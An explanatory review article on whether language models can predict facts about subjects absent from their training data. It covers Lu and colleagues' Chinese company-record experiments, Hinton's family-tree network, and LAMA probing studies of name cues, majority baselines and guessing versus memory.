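# Do language models generalise to facts they were never trained on, and how does this depend on the type of fact?

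## What does it mean to answer a fact the model was never trained on?

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. The training text contains many statements about companies, people and places, so the model can answer many factual questions by reproducing those statements. It can also sometimes answer correctly when its training data never contained the fact, because the name in the question, or something else the model has learned about that company, person or place, makes one answer more likely than the others. How often this works depends strongly on the type of fact.

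In *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on a large table of Chinese company records and tested them on companies absent from the training data. One training record gave the longitude of Zhangjiajie Natural Agriculture Development, a firm named after a city in Hunan province, as 110.4939900034971. The test included two builders and a supermarket that also had Zhangjiajie in their names, and the model gave the same longitude for all three. This was exactly right for one builder, but too far east by roughly 300 metres for the other (true longitude 110.490945197) and 1.2 kilometres for the supermarket (110.48127269239656). The study's scoring rule counts both of those answers as wrong.

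The model was never trained on the locations of the three firms, but their names contained a city whose longitude was in its training data. A *cue* is any information, in a name or in what a model has already learned about the thing named, that makes some answers more likely than others.

During training, a language model repeatedly processes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the token that actually came next more probable. Developers first train the model on a broad collection of text, which is called *pretraining*. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as a few hundred sentences that each state one fact.

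### Facts, subjects and relations

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and answer. Lu and colleagues give the example (SpaceX, chief executive, Elon Musk). The *subject* is the entity the fact is about, here SpaceX. The *relation* is the type of fact, and corresponds to a column in a table. To test a model on a triple, the experimenter puts the subject and relation into a fixed sentence, such as one ending "the 'Longitude' of the company X is:", and has the model complete it.

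Two percentages follow from this set-up. The *memorisation rate* is the share of trained facts that the model reproduces correctly:

memorisation rate = trained facts answered correctly ÷ all trained facts

*Generalisation accuracy* is calculated in the same way as the memorisation rate, but over *held-out facts*, which the experimenter keeps out of training and uses only for the test. A lookup table would have a memorisation rate of 100% and a generalisation accuracy of zero, because it contains no answer for a subject that is not in it.

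It makes sense to calculate both figures separately for each relation, because some facts are much easier to predict than others, and an average over both types would not describe either. A company's legal form is often part of its name, which makes the name a very strong cue. An *arbitrary fact*, such as most of the digits in a registration number, has no cue that helps to predict it, so a model can only memorise it or look it up.

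### Wording, entailment and likelihood

An experimenter can hold out three quite different things, and success means something different in each case.

Sometimes only the wording of the test question is new. Suppose a model is trained on the sentence "Paris is located in Europe" and the test asks which continent Paris belongs to. The training data already contained this fact, so the test measures how well the model handles paraphrase.

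Another is an *entailed fact*, which must be true if certain other facts are true. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (Mehri and Schütze, 2026) cites an example from earlier work: if John lives in Tokyo, Tokyo is in Japan and people in Japan speak Japanese, then people speak Japanese where John lives. A model that gets the premises right but the conclusion wrong has failed at deduction, a separate skill with its own literature.

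The remaining possibility is that the known facts make the unseen fact likely without guaranteeing it. Mehri and Schütze give the example of a woman called Mary, whose native language is never mentioned in the training text. In that text, she grew up in France, went to French schools, wrote books in French and worked in French-speaking institutions. Each detail is evidence that her native language is French, but her parents might have raised her in Portuguese. Mehri and Schütze use the term *statistical generalisation* for inferring an unseen fact from a regularity that usually holds but has exceptions. The Zhangjiajie longitudes are another example, because firms named after a city are usually, but not always, located there.

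Whether models generalise to facts they were never trained on is a question about this last kind of inference. Even a perfect reasoner with the same evidence would sometimes be wrong about Mary, so the natural standard is below 100% accuracy, unlike in deduction.

Keeping the three apart takes careful test design. The table that Lu and colleagues used has two longitude columns, one of them taken from the mapping service Amap and rounded to fewer digits. If a model had trained on a company's Amap longitude, a right answer about its other longitude would have shown very little. Lu and colleagues avoided this problem by testing on companies whose records the model had not trained on. They used the same sentence template in training and testing, so their test did not involve new wording. Mehri and Schütze trained with four templates and tested unseen subjects with a fifth. Their test is slightly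 harder because a model could fail on the wording alone.

### Hinton's family trees

Tests of this kind are older than language models. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) trained a small neural network on the relationships within two invented families, one English and one Italian. The families had the same structure, with twelve people in each, and there were twelve types of relationship, from father to niece. Given a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "has aunt", the network had to activate the output unit for every person who fitted. The two families yielded 104 such questions. Hinton trained the network on 100 of them, repeating the set 1,500 times, and tested it on the other four.

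He did this twice, from different random starting weights. The network got all four test cases right in one run and three in the other. An answer counted as correct only if the right output units had an activity above 0.5 and all the others stayed below it. A random pick among 24 people would be right about once in 24 attempts, so luck is very unlikely to explain seven successes out of eight. However, eight attempts in a toy world are weak evidence of how often such a network would succeed in general.

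Hinton gave each person a separate input unit so that the inputs carried no information about who resembled whom. A layer of six units then had to re-encode all 24 people, too few for one unit per person. After training, one of the six distinguished the English from the Italians, another encoded generation and a third encoded the branch of the family. With features like these, a network can store general rules, such as that a woman in the oldest generation probably has a husband in the same generation. The rule applies even to a couple the network has never seen as a pair. Simple association would have favoured wrong answers, because in training each test person had appeared with other answers but never with the correct one.

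Later accounts of the experiment do not quite agree. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986), the better-known article in *Nature*, reports only that the network generalised correctly to the four missing cases. *Learning hierarchical structures with Linear Relational Embedding* (Paccanaro and Hinton, 2001) reports one or more errors, and gives the number of triples in the same trees as 112. That number is compatible with the original 104 questions, because four of the children have two uncles and two aunts each, so eight of the questions have two right answers.

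Kinship is also an imperfect precedent for work on statistical generalisation. In Paccanaro and Hinton's example, a man's father is Pietro and Pietro has a brother, Giovanni, so Giovanni must be the man's uncle. Facts like that are much closer to logically entailed than to merely likely. Hinton's inputs also contained no cues, whereas real names contain many.

### What "above chance" requires

To interpret a generalisation accuracy, we need to know what a model could score without learning anything about individual subjects. The lowest baseline is *uniform chance*, the accuracy of picking at random among the possible answers. With five possible answers, it is 20%.

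Uniform chance is too low a baseline for most real relations, because some answers are much more common than others. The *majority baseline* is the accuracy of always giving the relation's most common answer. Suppose a relation has five possible answers and 100 held-out subjects. One answer is correct for 60 of the subjects, and each of the other four is correct for ten. The majority baseline is then 60%, while uniform chance is 20%. A model that scores 62% is about three times as accurate as uniform chance, but it beats the majority baseline by only two subjects, and a different random sample of 100 subjects could easily change its score by five percentage points.

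*Class-balanced accuracy* reveals the problem. It is the accuracy for each group of subjects that share an answer, averaged across the groups, so a rare answer counts as much as a common one. The table shows it for the program and for two imaginary models that both score 62%.

| | Right, of 60 subjects with the commonest answer | Right, of 40 subjects with other answers | Plain accuracy | Class-balanced accuracy |
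|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the commonest answer | 60 | 0 | 60% | 20% |
| Model A | 60 | 2 | 62% | 24% |
| Model B | 36 | 26 | 62% | 64% |

Model A has learned almost nothing beyond which answer is common, while Model B can tell the subjects apart, yet both have the same plain accuracy. On class-balanced accuracy, Model A scores close to uniform chance, which is the score a constant answer always gets. However, class-balanced accuracy is noisy. In this example, one more correct response on a rare answer raises it by two points. It also doesn't reflect what a user would experience, since users mostly ask about common cases. Plain accuracy is a better measure of that, provided it is reported with the majority baseline.

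Real benchmarks have been as lopsided as the invented relation. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, examined LAMA, a widely used set of fill-in-the-blank questions about facts from the public database Wikidata. In its native-language relation 60% of the answers were French, and in its continent relation 72% were Antarctica. Wiland, Ploner and Akbik (2024), in *BEAR*, traced the Antarctica skew to random sampling from Wikidata, which lists many tiny islands off the Antarctic coast. Because of such skew, always giving the most common answer scored 22.0% on LAMA, against 31.1% for BERT, an early Google language model, with hand-written prompts. On a subset that excluded names that revealed the answer, BERT scored 21.8%, below the 23.8% for always giving the most common answer. Wiland and colleagues built a benchmark in which every answer to a relation occurs equally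 often, so always giving the same answer scores no better than random guessing. Mehri and Schütze instead leave the skew in the data and use class-balanced accuracy.

Studies also differ in what they accept as a right answer. Lu and colleagues use *exact match*, where the model writes out its answer freely and every character has to agree with the record. For a longitude with a dozen decimals, an answer 300 metres away gets no credit, and random guessing would score almost zero. Mehri and Schütze compare only the probabilities that the model assigns to the relation's possible answers and take the highest, so the model cannot be marked wrong for writing something outside that list. A score of 30% under one rule is therefore not comparable with 30% under the other. Exact match can also give a high score to a constant answer when the data are skewed. If nearly all companies in a table had the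 same legal form, always answering with that form would be right nearly every time.

A model that beats the majority baseline is responding to something about the subject, but possibly only to the words in its name. Researchers who probed models for stored facts had tended to assume that facts about some subjects reveal nothing about others, so that knowing Dante was born in Florence would not help predict where John Donne was born. Zhong and colleagues trained a very simple word-counting classifier on one set of Wikidata facts and tested it on LAMA's, which did not overlap with them. It averaged 24.6% across relations, compared with 17.3% for the most common answer in the training set. For the manufacturer of a product, the scores were 62.0% and 8.9%, because the classifier had learned to predict Chevrolet from names like Chevrolet Impala. This is a crude form of statistical generalisation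 that needs no language model, so a language model has to beat such a classifier before we can conclude that it uses more than the words in the name.

A model can also seem to predict a fact that it partly remembers. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) fine-tuned a model on identifiers from the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary in biology in which each term has its own code number. These facts are close to arbitrary, and both uniform chance and the majority baseline are near zero. The model was tested on 379 held-out terms that it had got wrong before fine-tuning, and it gave the correct code for 5.8% of them at some point during 20 passes through the training data. Nearly all of those successes came from about 40 terms whose codes the model had shown traces of knowing before fine-tuning. Generalisation to the other 338 or so was negligible. Fine-tuning had mostly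 helped the model recall facts it had partly stored, which a comparison with chance alone would not have shown.

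## How well do models trained on some companies' records answer for other companies?

The Zhangjiajie longitudes come from a paper on memorisation that Lu and colleagues released in June 2024. Part of the paper is the first direct measurement of how well language models predict facts about companies outside their training data, and how much this depends on the type of fact. Lu and colleagues call it surprising that, for most fields in their table, small models gave the correct answer for at least some unseen companies.

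The study by Lu and colleagues was the first only in a narrow sense, because Zhong and colleagues had already shown in 2021 that facts about some subjects help to predict facts about others. Zhong and colleagues wanted to know how far this inflated scores on a benchmark, whereas Lu and colleagues studied the prediction itself, using far more facts and a table in which every company has the same fields.

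### The table and the models

INTSIG, a Chinese data company, supplied the records as a table with ten million rows, one per company, and 22 columns. One column holds the company's name, which is the subject of every fact. The other 21 are the relations, called fields here.

| Fields | Example | Average answer length, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Credit number, organisation number, registration number | 707414389 | 6.5 to 14.5 |
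| Legal representative | Lidong Zhang | 2.7 |
| Three dates (founding, incorporation, start of business term) | 2003.11.2 | 8.7 to 10.0 |
| Longitude and latitude, each in two versions | 116.497976 | 8.9 to 15.1 |
| Registered capital | ¥10^5 | 4.2 |
| Registration authority, district code | Shanghai AIC | 6.0 to 6.1 |
| Company type, type code | Co., Ltd. | 4.0 to 7.6 |
| Status, status code | Open | 4.0 to 7.5 |
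| Representative's title, title code, type of representative | Executive Director | 1.0 to 6.6 |

The legal representative is the person who can act for the company in law, and the title is that person's position.

Lu and colleagues turned each fact into a separate training example, with one fixed sentence per field. Their models used the architecture of Qwen-1.5, a family of language models from Alibaba, and had between 20 million and 500 million parameters (weights).

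Most of these models started from random weights, with no knowledge of Chinese, geography or business, so everything they can use to answer for an unseen company comes from the records of other companies. They also cannot have learned about the test companies from other text, which is hard to rule out for a model pretrained on web text.

For the comparison between fields, Lu and colleagues trained two tiny models, one with 44 million parameters and one with 30 million, each on ten million facts. Most of these parameters only convert tokens into lists of numbers, which leaves 5.1 million for all other processing in the larger model and 1.3 million in the smaller. Ten million facts is more than ten times as many as the larger model could memorise almost perfectly, even after about 1,000 passes through the data.

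In their experiments on memory capacity, Lu and colleagues picked companies at random and used every field for each company. If they did the same here, ten million facts would cover about 480,000 companies, or just under 5% of the table.

### From legal form to registration number

The name of one test company, Hunan Chuangneng Investment Co., Ltd., contains a province, a brand, a line of business and a legal form. All of these, except perhaps the brand, are clues to some of the fields.

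Both models scored above zero on most of the 21 fields. Lu and colleagues show the scores as bars without printed values, so exact percentages are not available. The charts start with the identifiers and the legal representative, continue through dates, coordinates and registered capital, and end with type, status and title. The order is the same for both models, except that two date fields swap places. It may well be a ranking by score, although Lu and colleagues do not describe it as one. Their worked examples for three of the fields are more informative than the charts.

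The model gave the correct company type for all seven unseen companies in the examples. Five of them have names that indicate the type almost directly, with three ending in "Co., Ltd." and two in "Branch". The other two, a department store in Changsha and a hotel in Taoyuan County, have no legal form in their names, and the model answered "sole proprietorship" for both. It must have learned that businesses with names like these are usually sole proprietorships, so these two answers are more truly predictions than the other five.

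**Registered capital** is the amount that a company's owners commit to it. All the amounts in the examples are powers of ten, so a model only has to get the order of magnitude right to match exactly.

| Unseen company | Model's answer | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Yongzhou City Handsome Sister Fruit Shop | ¥10,000 | ¥10,000 |
| Yueyang City Chenghong Fruit Shop | ¥10,000 | ¥100,000 |
| Hunan Diamond Financing Guarantee Co., Ltd. | ¥100 million | ¥100 million |
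| Xiangtan Urban Development Investment and Management Group Co., Ltd. | ¥100 million | ¥1 billion |

The training data contained a fruit shop with a capital of ¥10,000 and an asset manager with ¥100 million. The model gave the same amounts for four unseen companies in similar lines of business. Two of its answers were wrong by a factor of ten, but the two kinds of business differ in capital by a factor of ten thousand. The line of business therefore indicates a company's rough capital but not the exact figure. Lu and colleagues suggest that a model could state a range in such cases.

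For longitude, the cue is a place name, as with the Zhangjiajie firms. The exact match among them extends to 13 decimals, and a difference of one in the last decimal is about ten nanometres on the ground. Two firms can only agree that precisely if they share an address, or if the database uses one default point for several firms whose location is not known more exactly. So an exact match may partly reflect how the database assigns coordinates.

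Exact match counts near misses as wrong, so the typical error in kilometres would be a much better measure of what the model has learned about location. Place names should also help the model predict latitude, district code and registration authority, but Lu and colleagues give no examples for those fields.

Each registration number belongs to a single company, so the number of a company left out of training never appears among the training answers. The model would have to produce a new string of mostly arbitrary digits.

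The legal representative is a slightly different case because the answer is short and one person can represent several companies. The test companies include branches, such as the Nanhu branch of a supermarket company in Yueyang. If a branch and its parent have the same representative, a model trained on the parent's record could answer correctly for the branch by associating the two. Lu and colleagues do not mention keeping related companies together when splitting the data into training and test sets. Any success in this field might therefore come from links between related companies, in which case it would not carry over to unrelated ones.

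### More training facts

Lu and colleagues also varied the number of training facts and measured the *test loss*, which is low when the model gives high probability to the correct answers for unseen companies. It fell as a power law:

L(D) = D_c × D^(α_D)

L is the test loss, D is the number of training facts, and D_c and α_D are constants that Lu and colleagues fitted to the results. The exponent α_D must be negative for the loss to fall as D grows. Under a power law, every doubling of the data reduces the loss by the same percentage. The paper does not give the fitted constants, but with a hypothetical exponent of −0.1, each doubling would lower the loss by 7%, and halving the loss would take about 1,000 times as many facts. The fits cover models with 44M and 97M parameters, trained on up to roughly 12 million facts.

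Kaplan and colleagues found the same kind of law for ordinary pretraining in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), and Lu and colleagues infer that models learn facts by a similar mechanism to other knowledge. The shape of the curve is weak evidence for this, because very different learning processes can produce power laws. *The AI Hippocampus* (2026), a survey of memory in AI systems, calls the result promising for generalisation to unseen facts but adds no new data.

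The loss could have fallen without accuracy rising. A model can learn to put more probability on the first few digits of a longitude, which lowers the loss, without getting any more longitudes completely right. The lengths in the table above show that coordinates and identifiers make up about half of the tokens in a company's answers. If Lu and colleagues averaged the loss over tokens, as is usual, about half of it comes from fields in which exact matches are difficult or nearly impossible.

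### Pretrained and random starting weights

Lu and colleagues report overall percentages for generalisation only for their largest model, which has 0.5 billion parameters. They trained it twice on 4.3 million facts, once from random weights and once from pretrained Qwen weights.

| Starting weights | Memorisation rate | Generalisation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 100% | 30.43% |
| Pretrained | 100% | 32.64% |

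Both versions memorised every training fact and still correctly answered almost a third of the questions about unseen companies. A model can therefore generalise even when it has enough capacity to memorise everything, so a lack of room for individual facts may not be why the 44M model learned general patterns.

Pretraining added just 2.2 percentage points, which seems little given that it included a great deal of Chinese text and should have taught the model where Hunan is. A likely reason is that millions of company records teach the useful associations anyway, in the exact format the test requires. Ordinary text is unlikely to teach a model which default coordinate a database uses for Zhangjiajie.

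Even the small gain is uncertain. Lu and colleagues report one run of each kind and do not give the number of held-out facts. A gap of 2.2 points could easily be chance with 1,000 facts, but it would be well outside the usual sampling error with 10,000. The company information is also public, so the pretrained model may already have read some of the test answers. Lu and colleagues left a closer study of pretraining to later work.

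### Does the model beat the most common answer?

Scoring above zero is hard for registration numbers but trivial for a field like status, where "Open" might be the right answer for nearly every company. Lu and colleagues do not report a majority baseline (the accuracy from always giving the most common answer) for any field.

This also affects the overall figure of 30%. Seven of the 21 fields probably have few common answers: type, status and title, the codes for these three, and the type of representative. Suppose the most common answer in each of the seven is correct for 90% of companies, and the held-out facts are spread evenly over all fields. A program that always gave those seven answers and got everything else wrong would average 30%, almost the same as the model trained from random weights. The 90% is invented, and the true figure may well be much lower. But unless we know the true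 figure, we can't tell from the average how much the model learned from companies' names.

One reason to think that the model did learn from names is that its answers change with the name in sensible ways. In the seven examples for company type, giving the same answer every time would have been right at most three times, whereas the model was right all seven times. It also predicted very different amounts of capital for fruit shops and finance companies. However, Lu and colleagues chose these examples as illustrations, so they show that the model can use names but not how often it does.

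The other reason is that test loss kept falling over millions of facts. A few thousand records are enough to learn that most companies are open or that a certain legal form is common. If the models had learned only such overall frequencies, more data would soon have stopped helping. The continued improvement is what one would expect if each batch of records taught the models about a few more towns and lines of business.

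That fall in test loss could instead come from reduced overconfidence. A model trained on few facts can memorise all of them, and it then tends to be overconfident about companies it has not seen, which raises the test loss. Training on more facts makes memorisation harder and reduces the overconfidence, even if the model learns nothing new about names. Lu and colleagues did not separate this effect from learning about names.

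A control that Zhong and colleagues had used three years earlier would have helped. They took BERT models with random weights, which contain no facts, and tuned only the prompt on 800 known facts per relation. Any correct answer about other subjects then had to come from patterns in those 800 facts. They found a non-trivial number of correct answers, and separated those that were simply the most common answer in the training data from the rest. Only the rest are evidence that the model distinguishes between subjects. The company results could be split the same way without further training.

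### Are facts that are easier to memorise also easier to predict?

Lu and colleagues found that, across the 21 fields, fields with higher memorisation rates also had higher generalisation accuracy. They explain both by how strongly the company's name correlates with the answer. If companies with names ending in "Branch" nearly always have the same legal form, the model can learn a single rule that covers thousands of training companies and also works for new ones. Without such a pattern, it has to store each answer separately, which doesn't help it answer for new companies.

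This is plausible, but a field where most companies have the same value would produce the same pattern. If 90% of companies have the same status, a model that ignores names and always gives that status will have a memorisation rate of 90% and a generalisation accuracy of about 90%. Answer length could contribute too, because a one-token answer offers fewer chances of a mistake than a 15-token answer, for trained and unseen companies alike. But length cannot fully explain the pattern, because the name of a legal representative averages only 2.7 tokens and is still hard to predict.

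How easy a field is to memorise also varies more than we would expect from the explanation. In one experiment, Lu and colleagues trained the 30M model on 200,000 facts from a single field at a time. It memorised 38.9% of the legal representatives, 30.7% of the credit numbers and only 20.9% of the longitudes. In another, with 100,000 facts per field, longitude was the easiest of the three. The first ranking is hard to reconcile with the general claim, since a place name is a cue to longitude and a credit number has no comparable cue. Lu and colleagues do not discuss the reversal. The correlation across all 21 fields may still be real, because it comes from models trained on all the fields together, but it does not mean that a field's memorisation rate can replace a test on unseen companies.

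Lu and colleagues also tested whether learning one field of a company's record affects how well a model memorises another. They trained a 20M-parameter model for 1,000 passes on 400,000 facts from one field, or on 400,000 from each of two fields for the same companies. Some pairs, such as type and type code or title and title code, contain the same information in different notation. Learning both fields of such a pair together raised the memorisation rates, even though the model had twice as many facts to store. The rates fell for unrelated pairs, such as longitude and legal representative.

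The gains were limited. Judging by the charts' scales, they were at most about 20 percentage points for type and about five for title, where the model already memorised at least 94% of the facts. Still, the result suggests that the model stored something about each company that it used for both fields. Lu and colleagues found no such benefit when they added reversed versions of the same facts or differences that follow from them, so redundancy alone was not enough.

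However, the model was trained on both fields, so this tested memorisation. Testing generalisation would mean training a model on one company's type and on other companies' codes, then asking for the first company's code. Lu and colleagues did not report such a test.

### Larger models and later work

No one appears to have repeated the company test with larger models, on the same table or a similar one. Lu and colleagues checked their capacity results on Wikidata but report generalisation only for company records. Their comparison between fields therefore relies on two models with fewer than 50 million parameters and one country's company names, which are unusually informative.

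The closest work with larger models at the time was *Can Language Models Act as Knowledge Bases at Scale?* (He, Wang and Wang, 2024), which came out four months earlier. The researchers trained four models on 46 million facts from Wikidata. The largest was LLaMA-2 with 13 billion parameters, 26 times the size of Lu and colleagues' largest model. It scored 81.64% on a sample of the trained facts, with partial credit for overlapping words. The researchers then asked the models for facts that Wikidata lacked, including 350 for which people had supplied the correct answers. The models could infer missing facts to some extent.

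This supports the general finding but is weaker evidence of prediction, because all four models started from pretrained weights. A fact missing from Wikidata may well appear in ordinary web text, so the models could have remembered some of the correct answers. He et al. also removed geographical coordinates from the data, so their study has no result to compare with the one for longitude.

Later research has mostly focused on memorisation. *Capacity Matters* (2025) uses small models and medical facts to study how much a model can store. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) notes that Lu and colleagues measured how capacity grows with model size after only 50 to 200 passes through the data, although recall kept improving for up to 1,000 passes. Longer training might therefore have given better results. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026)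 cites the 2024 paper for its law of fact memorisation, which it distinguishes from memorising text word for word.

Some evidence suggests that the company results would not necessarily improve with model size. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) examines how models extend a newly learned property to related kinds of things. In Pythia, a family of open models of many sizes, the larger models memorised the new information faster but were slower to generalise it correctly. However, that comparison covers only the first 1,000 steps of additional training with a fixed amount of data, and the task is quite different from predicting a company's legal form.

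Mehri and Schütze wrote in October 2026 that statistical generalisation of facts "has received little attention", and noted that Lu and colleagues had investigated it, focusing on scaling laws. Mehri and Schütze's own study comes closest to a larger follow-up to the company study. It covers eleven models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, four to 54 times the size of the largest model in the company study. However, they tested relations made by giving known answers arbitrary new labels, so their results do not show how accurately a larger model would fill in the real fields of a company table.

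## How can a prediction be told apart from a memory?

Lu and colleagues could rule out memory for the models they trained from random weights. For a model trained on web text, nobody has a list of the facts in its training data. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model completing "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden". The training text may have stated Lindgren's birthplace. But the model may instead have learned that women called Astrid are often Swedish, or that Lindgren wrote in Swedish. It may also have guessed the right country by chance.

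Wrong answers are ambiguous too, because the model may still have stored the fact, as with the Gene Ontology codes that a model had partly stored before fine-tuning. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested models with ten questions on each of 2,150 facts and found that they often fail to recall facts they have stored. The models could not recall 25% to 33% of the facts without writing out some reasoning first.

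### Removing facts that names give away

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) introduced the LAMA benchmark, which counts a model as knowing a fact if it correctly fills in a blank in a sentence stating that fact. The main part of LAMA has up to 1,000 facts and one hand-written sentence template for each of 41 Wikidata relations. Every answer is a single word, which the model has to rank above about 21,000 others.

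BERT-large got 32.3% right overall. On capitals it got 74.5%, against 1.8% for always giving the most common answer. The gap was much smaller for relations such as place of birth, where many subjects share an answer (34.2% against 23.9%), and smaller still for relations such as shared borders, where a subject can have several answers (24.3% against 22.0%).

Petroni and colleagues warned that BERT might get answers right merely because it had learned which words tend to occur together. One of their results suggests this. BERT did better when the answer was frequent in its training text, but not when the subject was. If it were mostly recalling facts about each subject, we would expect the subject's frequency to matter.

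In *E-BERT*, Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019) showed how well BERT could guess facts from names alone. Asked for the native language of the actor Jean Marais, BERT correctly answered French. For four other French-speaking actors, it gave wrong answers that were plausible guesses from their names: Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, Albanian for Orane Demazis, Spanish for Sylvia Lopez and English for Annick Alane.

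Poerner and colleagues measured the effect by deleting LAMA questions in which a name hints at the answer. A name-match filter removed every question whose answer is part of the subject's name, such as who makes the Fiat Multipla. This deleted 12% of all questions and 81% of those about manufacturers. A person-name filter then used BERT to predict the language, city or country associated with each part of a person's name, and removed the question if the right answer was among BERT's top three predictions. This deleted 58% of the questions about native language and 56% of those about nationality.

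| | All questions | After name-match filter | After both filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 29.2% | 22.3% | 20.2% |
| BERT-base with an entity vector in place of the name | 29.1% | 29.2% | 28.2% |

The second row is a control. The model receives an entity vector, a list of numbers that represents the subject's Wikipedia page, so it can't see how the name is spelled. Its score hardly changes after filtering, so the remaining questions are harder mainly for a model that relies on names. But the entity vector reflects the words and links around the subject on Wikipedia, so it may contain other cues to the answer.

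Filtering does not show how the model answered any particular question. BERT may have stored that Jean Marais spoke French and also associate "Jean" with French, in which case the filter removes a question that BERT could answer from memory. Filters can also miss questions whose wording gives away the answer. Kalo and Fichtel (2022) applied a name-match filter to *KAMEL*, a harder benchmark with 234 relations, but the filter compares whole words, so it keeps a question asking for the opposite of an irrational number. Models that reached an F1 score (a combined measure of correctness and completeness) of 52.9% on LAMA reached only 17.6% on KAMEL, with scores on individual relations ranging from 0% to 93%. KAMEL also has longer answers, numbers and more obscure subjects, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from names.

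### Asking the question without the subject

A model can also take its answer from the wording of the question. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, tested this by removing the subject from BERT-large's prompts, so that a prompt about a birthplace said only that somebody was born in some place. They compared the model's answers with those it gave when the prompts included the subjects. In more than half of the relations, the correlation between the two distributions of answers was above 0.6. Cao and colleagues call this "guided guessing", in which the wording suggests a set of likely answers and the subject moderately influences the choice.

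They also built a version of LAMA in which each answer to a relation occurs equally often. The five most common answers covered 7.8% of the questions in an average relation, but the five answers BERT gave most often still made up 52.2% of its responses. Its accuracy fell from 30.4% to 16.5%.

Part of this fall may have another cause, because a set with evenly spread answers contains more rare answers, which appear less often in BERT's training text. The 16.5% score is still about ten times what always giving the same answer would score, so BERT clearly uses the subject. But this test can't show whether it uses a stored fact about the subject or only the subject's name.

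Scores also depend heavily on phrasing. When the task was to find out where people worked, the prompt "was born in" produced 40.3% correct answers, compared with 11.0% for "used to work in". Cao and colleagues attribute such gains to wording that favours answers common in the benchmark. Zhong and colleagues found that adding "a" to the end of "has the position of" raised the share of people for whom BERT answered "bishop" from 9.5% to 50.9%. The true share was 27.3%.

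### Models with nothing to remember

Zhong and colleagues tuned prompts for their control models with random weights, and they also fine-tuned one of these models on each LAMA relation. The table compares the fine-tuned model with a pretrained BERT whose prompt they tuned on the same facts.

| Relation | Random weights: correct | Of which the most common training answer | Pretrained: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
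| Manufacturer | 70.2% | 8.8% | 87.3% |
| Member of | 56.4% | 2.2% | 64.0% |
| Languages spoken | 28.2% | 12.0% | 76.1% |
| Occupation | 26.4% | 6.8% | 35.7% |
| Continent | 72.3% | 72.3% | 86.3% |
| Native language | 60.5% | 60.1% | 86.8% |
| Religion | 53.7% | 53.7% | 76.5% |
| Headquarters | 9.0% | 9.0% | 37.4% |
| Place of birth | 6.4% | 6.0% | 20.6% |
| Capital | 0.0% | 0.0% | 61.3% |

Manufacturers and memberships are easy to predict from words in the name. For continent and religion, the control model's whole score comes from repeating a single answer. It got no capitals right, so the pretrained model's correct answers about capitals must come from pretraining.

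The difference between the two columns can include better guessing as well as memory, as the native-language row shows. The control model had at most 800 examples to learn which names are Swedish or Italian, and it learned almost nothing except that French is common. A pretrained model has read far more names. The person-name filter marked 58% of these questions as guessable, so much of the 26-point gap could come from better guessing.

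A control model with random weights can also miss answers that a very simple strategy would get right. When asked what something is named after, the control model got 1.6% right. When Zhong and colleagues randomised only the layer that represents individual words and kept the rest of BERT, the score rose to 50.8%. This is probably because the pretrained layers can already copy a word from the subject's name into the blank, which a model with random weights would first have to learn.

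The controls are more informative when applied to methods for finding better prompts. Zhong and colleagues called a LAMA question easy if a control model or their word-counting classifier got it right, and hard otherwise. AutoPrompt, which uses known facts to search for good prompts, raised BERT's accuracy from 41.5% to 68.2% on easy questions, but only from 24.3% to 26.7% on hard ones. Most of the apparent gain in knowledge was therefore prediction from the facts used in the search. Zhong and colleagues add that some hard questions may still be predictable, and that the split can't show how a model reached any single answer.

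### Invented subjects and repeated questions

Another way to rule out memory is to ask about people who do not exist. Saynova and colleagues used invented names in PrISM, a method that sorts a model's answers into four scenarios. They applied it to GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models across seven relations.

| Scenario | Criteria | Example from GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
| Generic language modelling | The continuation is not a fact | "Nara also enjoyed success in" → "the" |
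| Guesswork | The answer is of the right type but appears under only one wording | "Sonar Kollektiv originated in" → "Russia" (in truth Berlin) |
| Heuristics recall | The answer is stable, the subject is invented, and the answer matches one kind of cue | "Hirashima Hideyoshi, who has a citizenship of" → "Japan" |
| Exact fact recall | The answer is stable and correct, the subject is well known, and no cue is found | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" → "Singapore" |

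An answer is stable if it is among the model's top three for at least five wordings of the question. The cue checks test whether the answer overlaps with the subject's name, whether the model associates the name with a particular country or city, and whether the model gives the same answer when a word like "he" or "it" replaces the subject. A subject counts as well known if its Wikipedia page had more than 1,000 views in 2019.

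Saynova and colleagues also checked 1,209 facts from CounterFact, a standard dataset in research on how models store knowledge. Earlier studies had treated these facts as known to GPT-2 XL because it answers them correctly. For 510 of them, the model may have relied on a heuristic, with 335 matching a cue in the wording, 155 a cue in the name and 20 both. Separately, 365 facts were about subjects so obscure that the model was unlikely to have memorised them, and 172 facts were in both groups. That leaves about 478 facts, or 40%, that the model probably recalled.

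These numbers are approximate. A cue may be present without the model using it, so some of the 510 could be real memories. CounterFact has only one wording per fact, so the 478 may include lucky guesses. The cue checks also miss many cues. They found none for 1,771 of GPT-2 XL's confident answers about invented subjects, such as its answer that "Nina Schopenhauer" worked in philosophy.

All the checks concern names and wording, not what else the model knows about the subject, which is a larger gap for anyone interested in statistical generalisation. A model that had only seen Thomas Ong's name next to Singaporean television programmes could pass every test for exact recall of his citizenship without having seen it stated.

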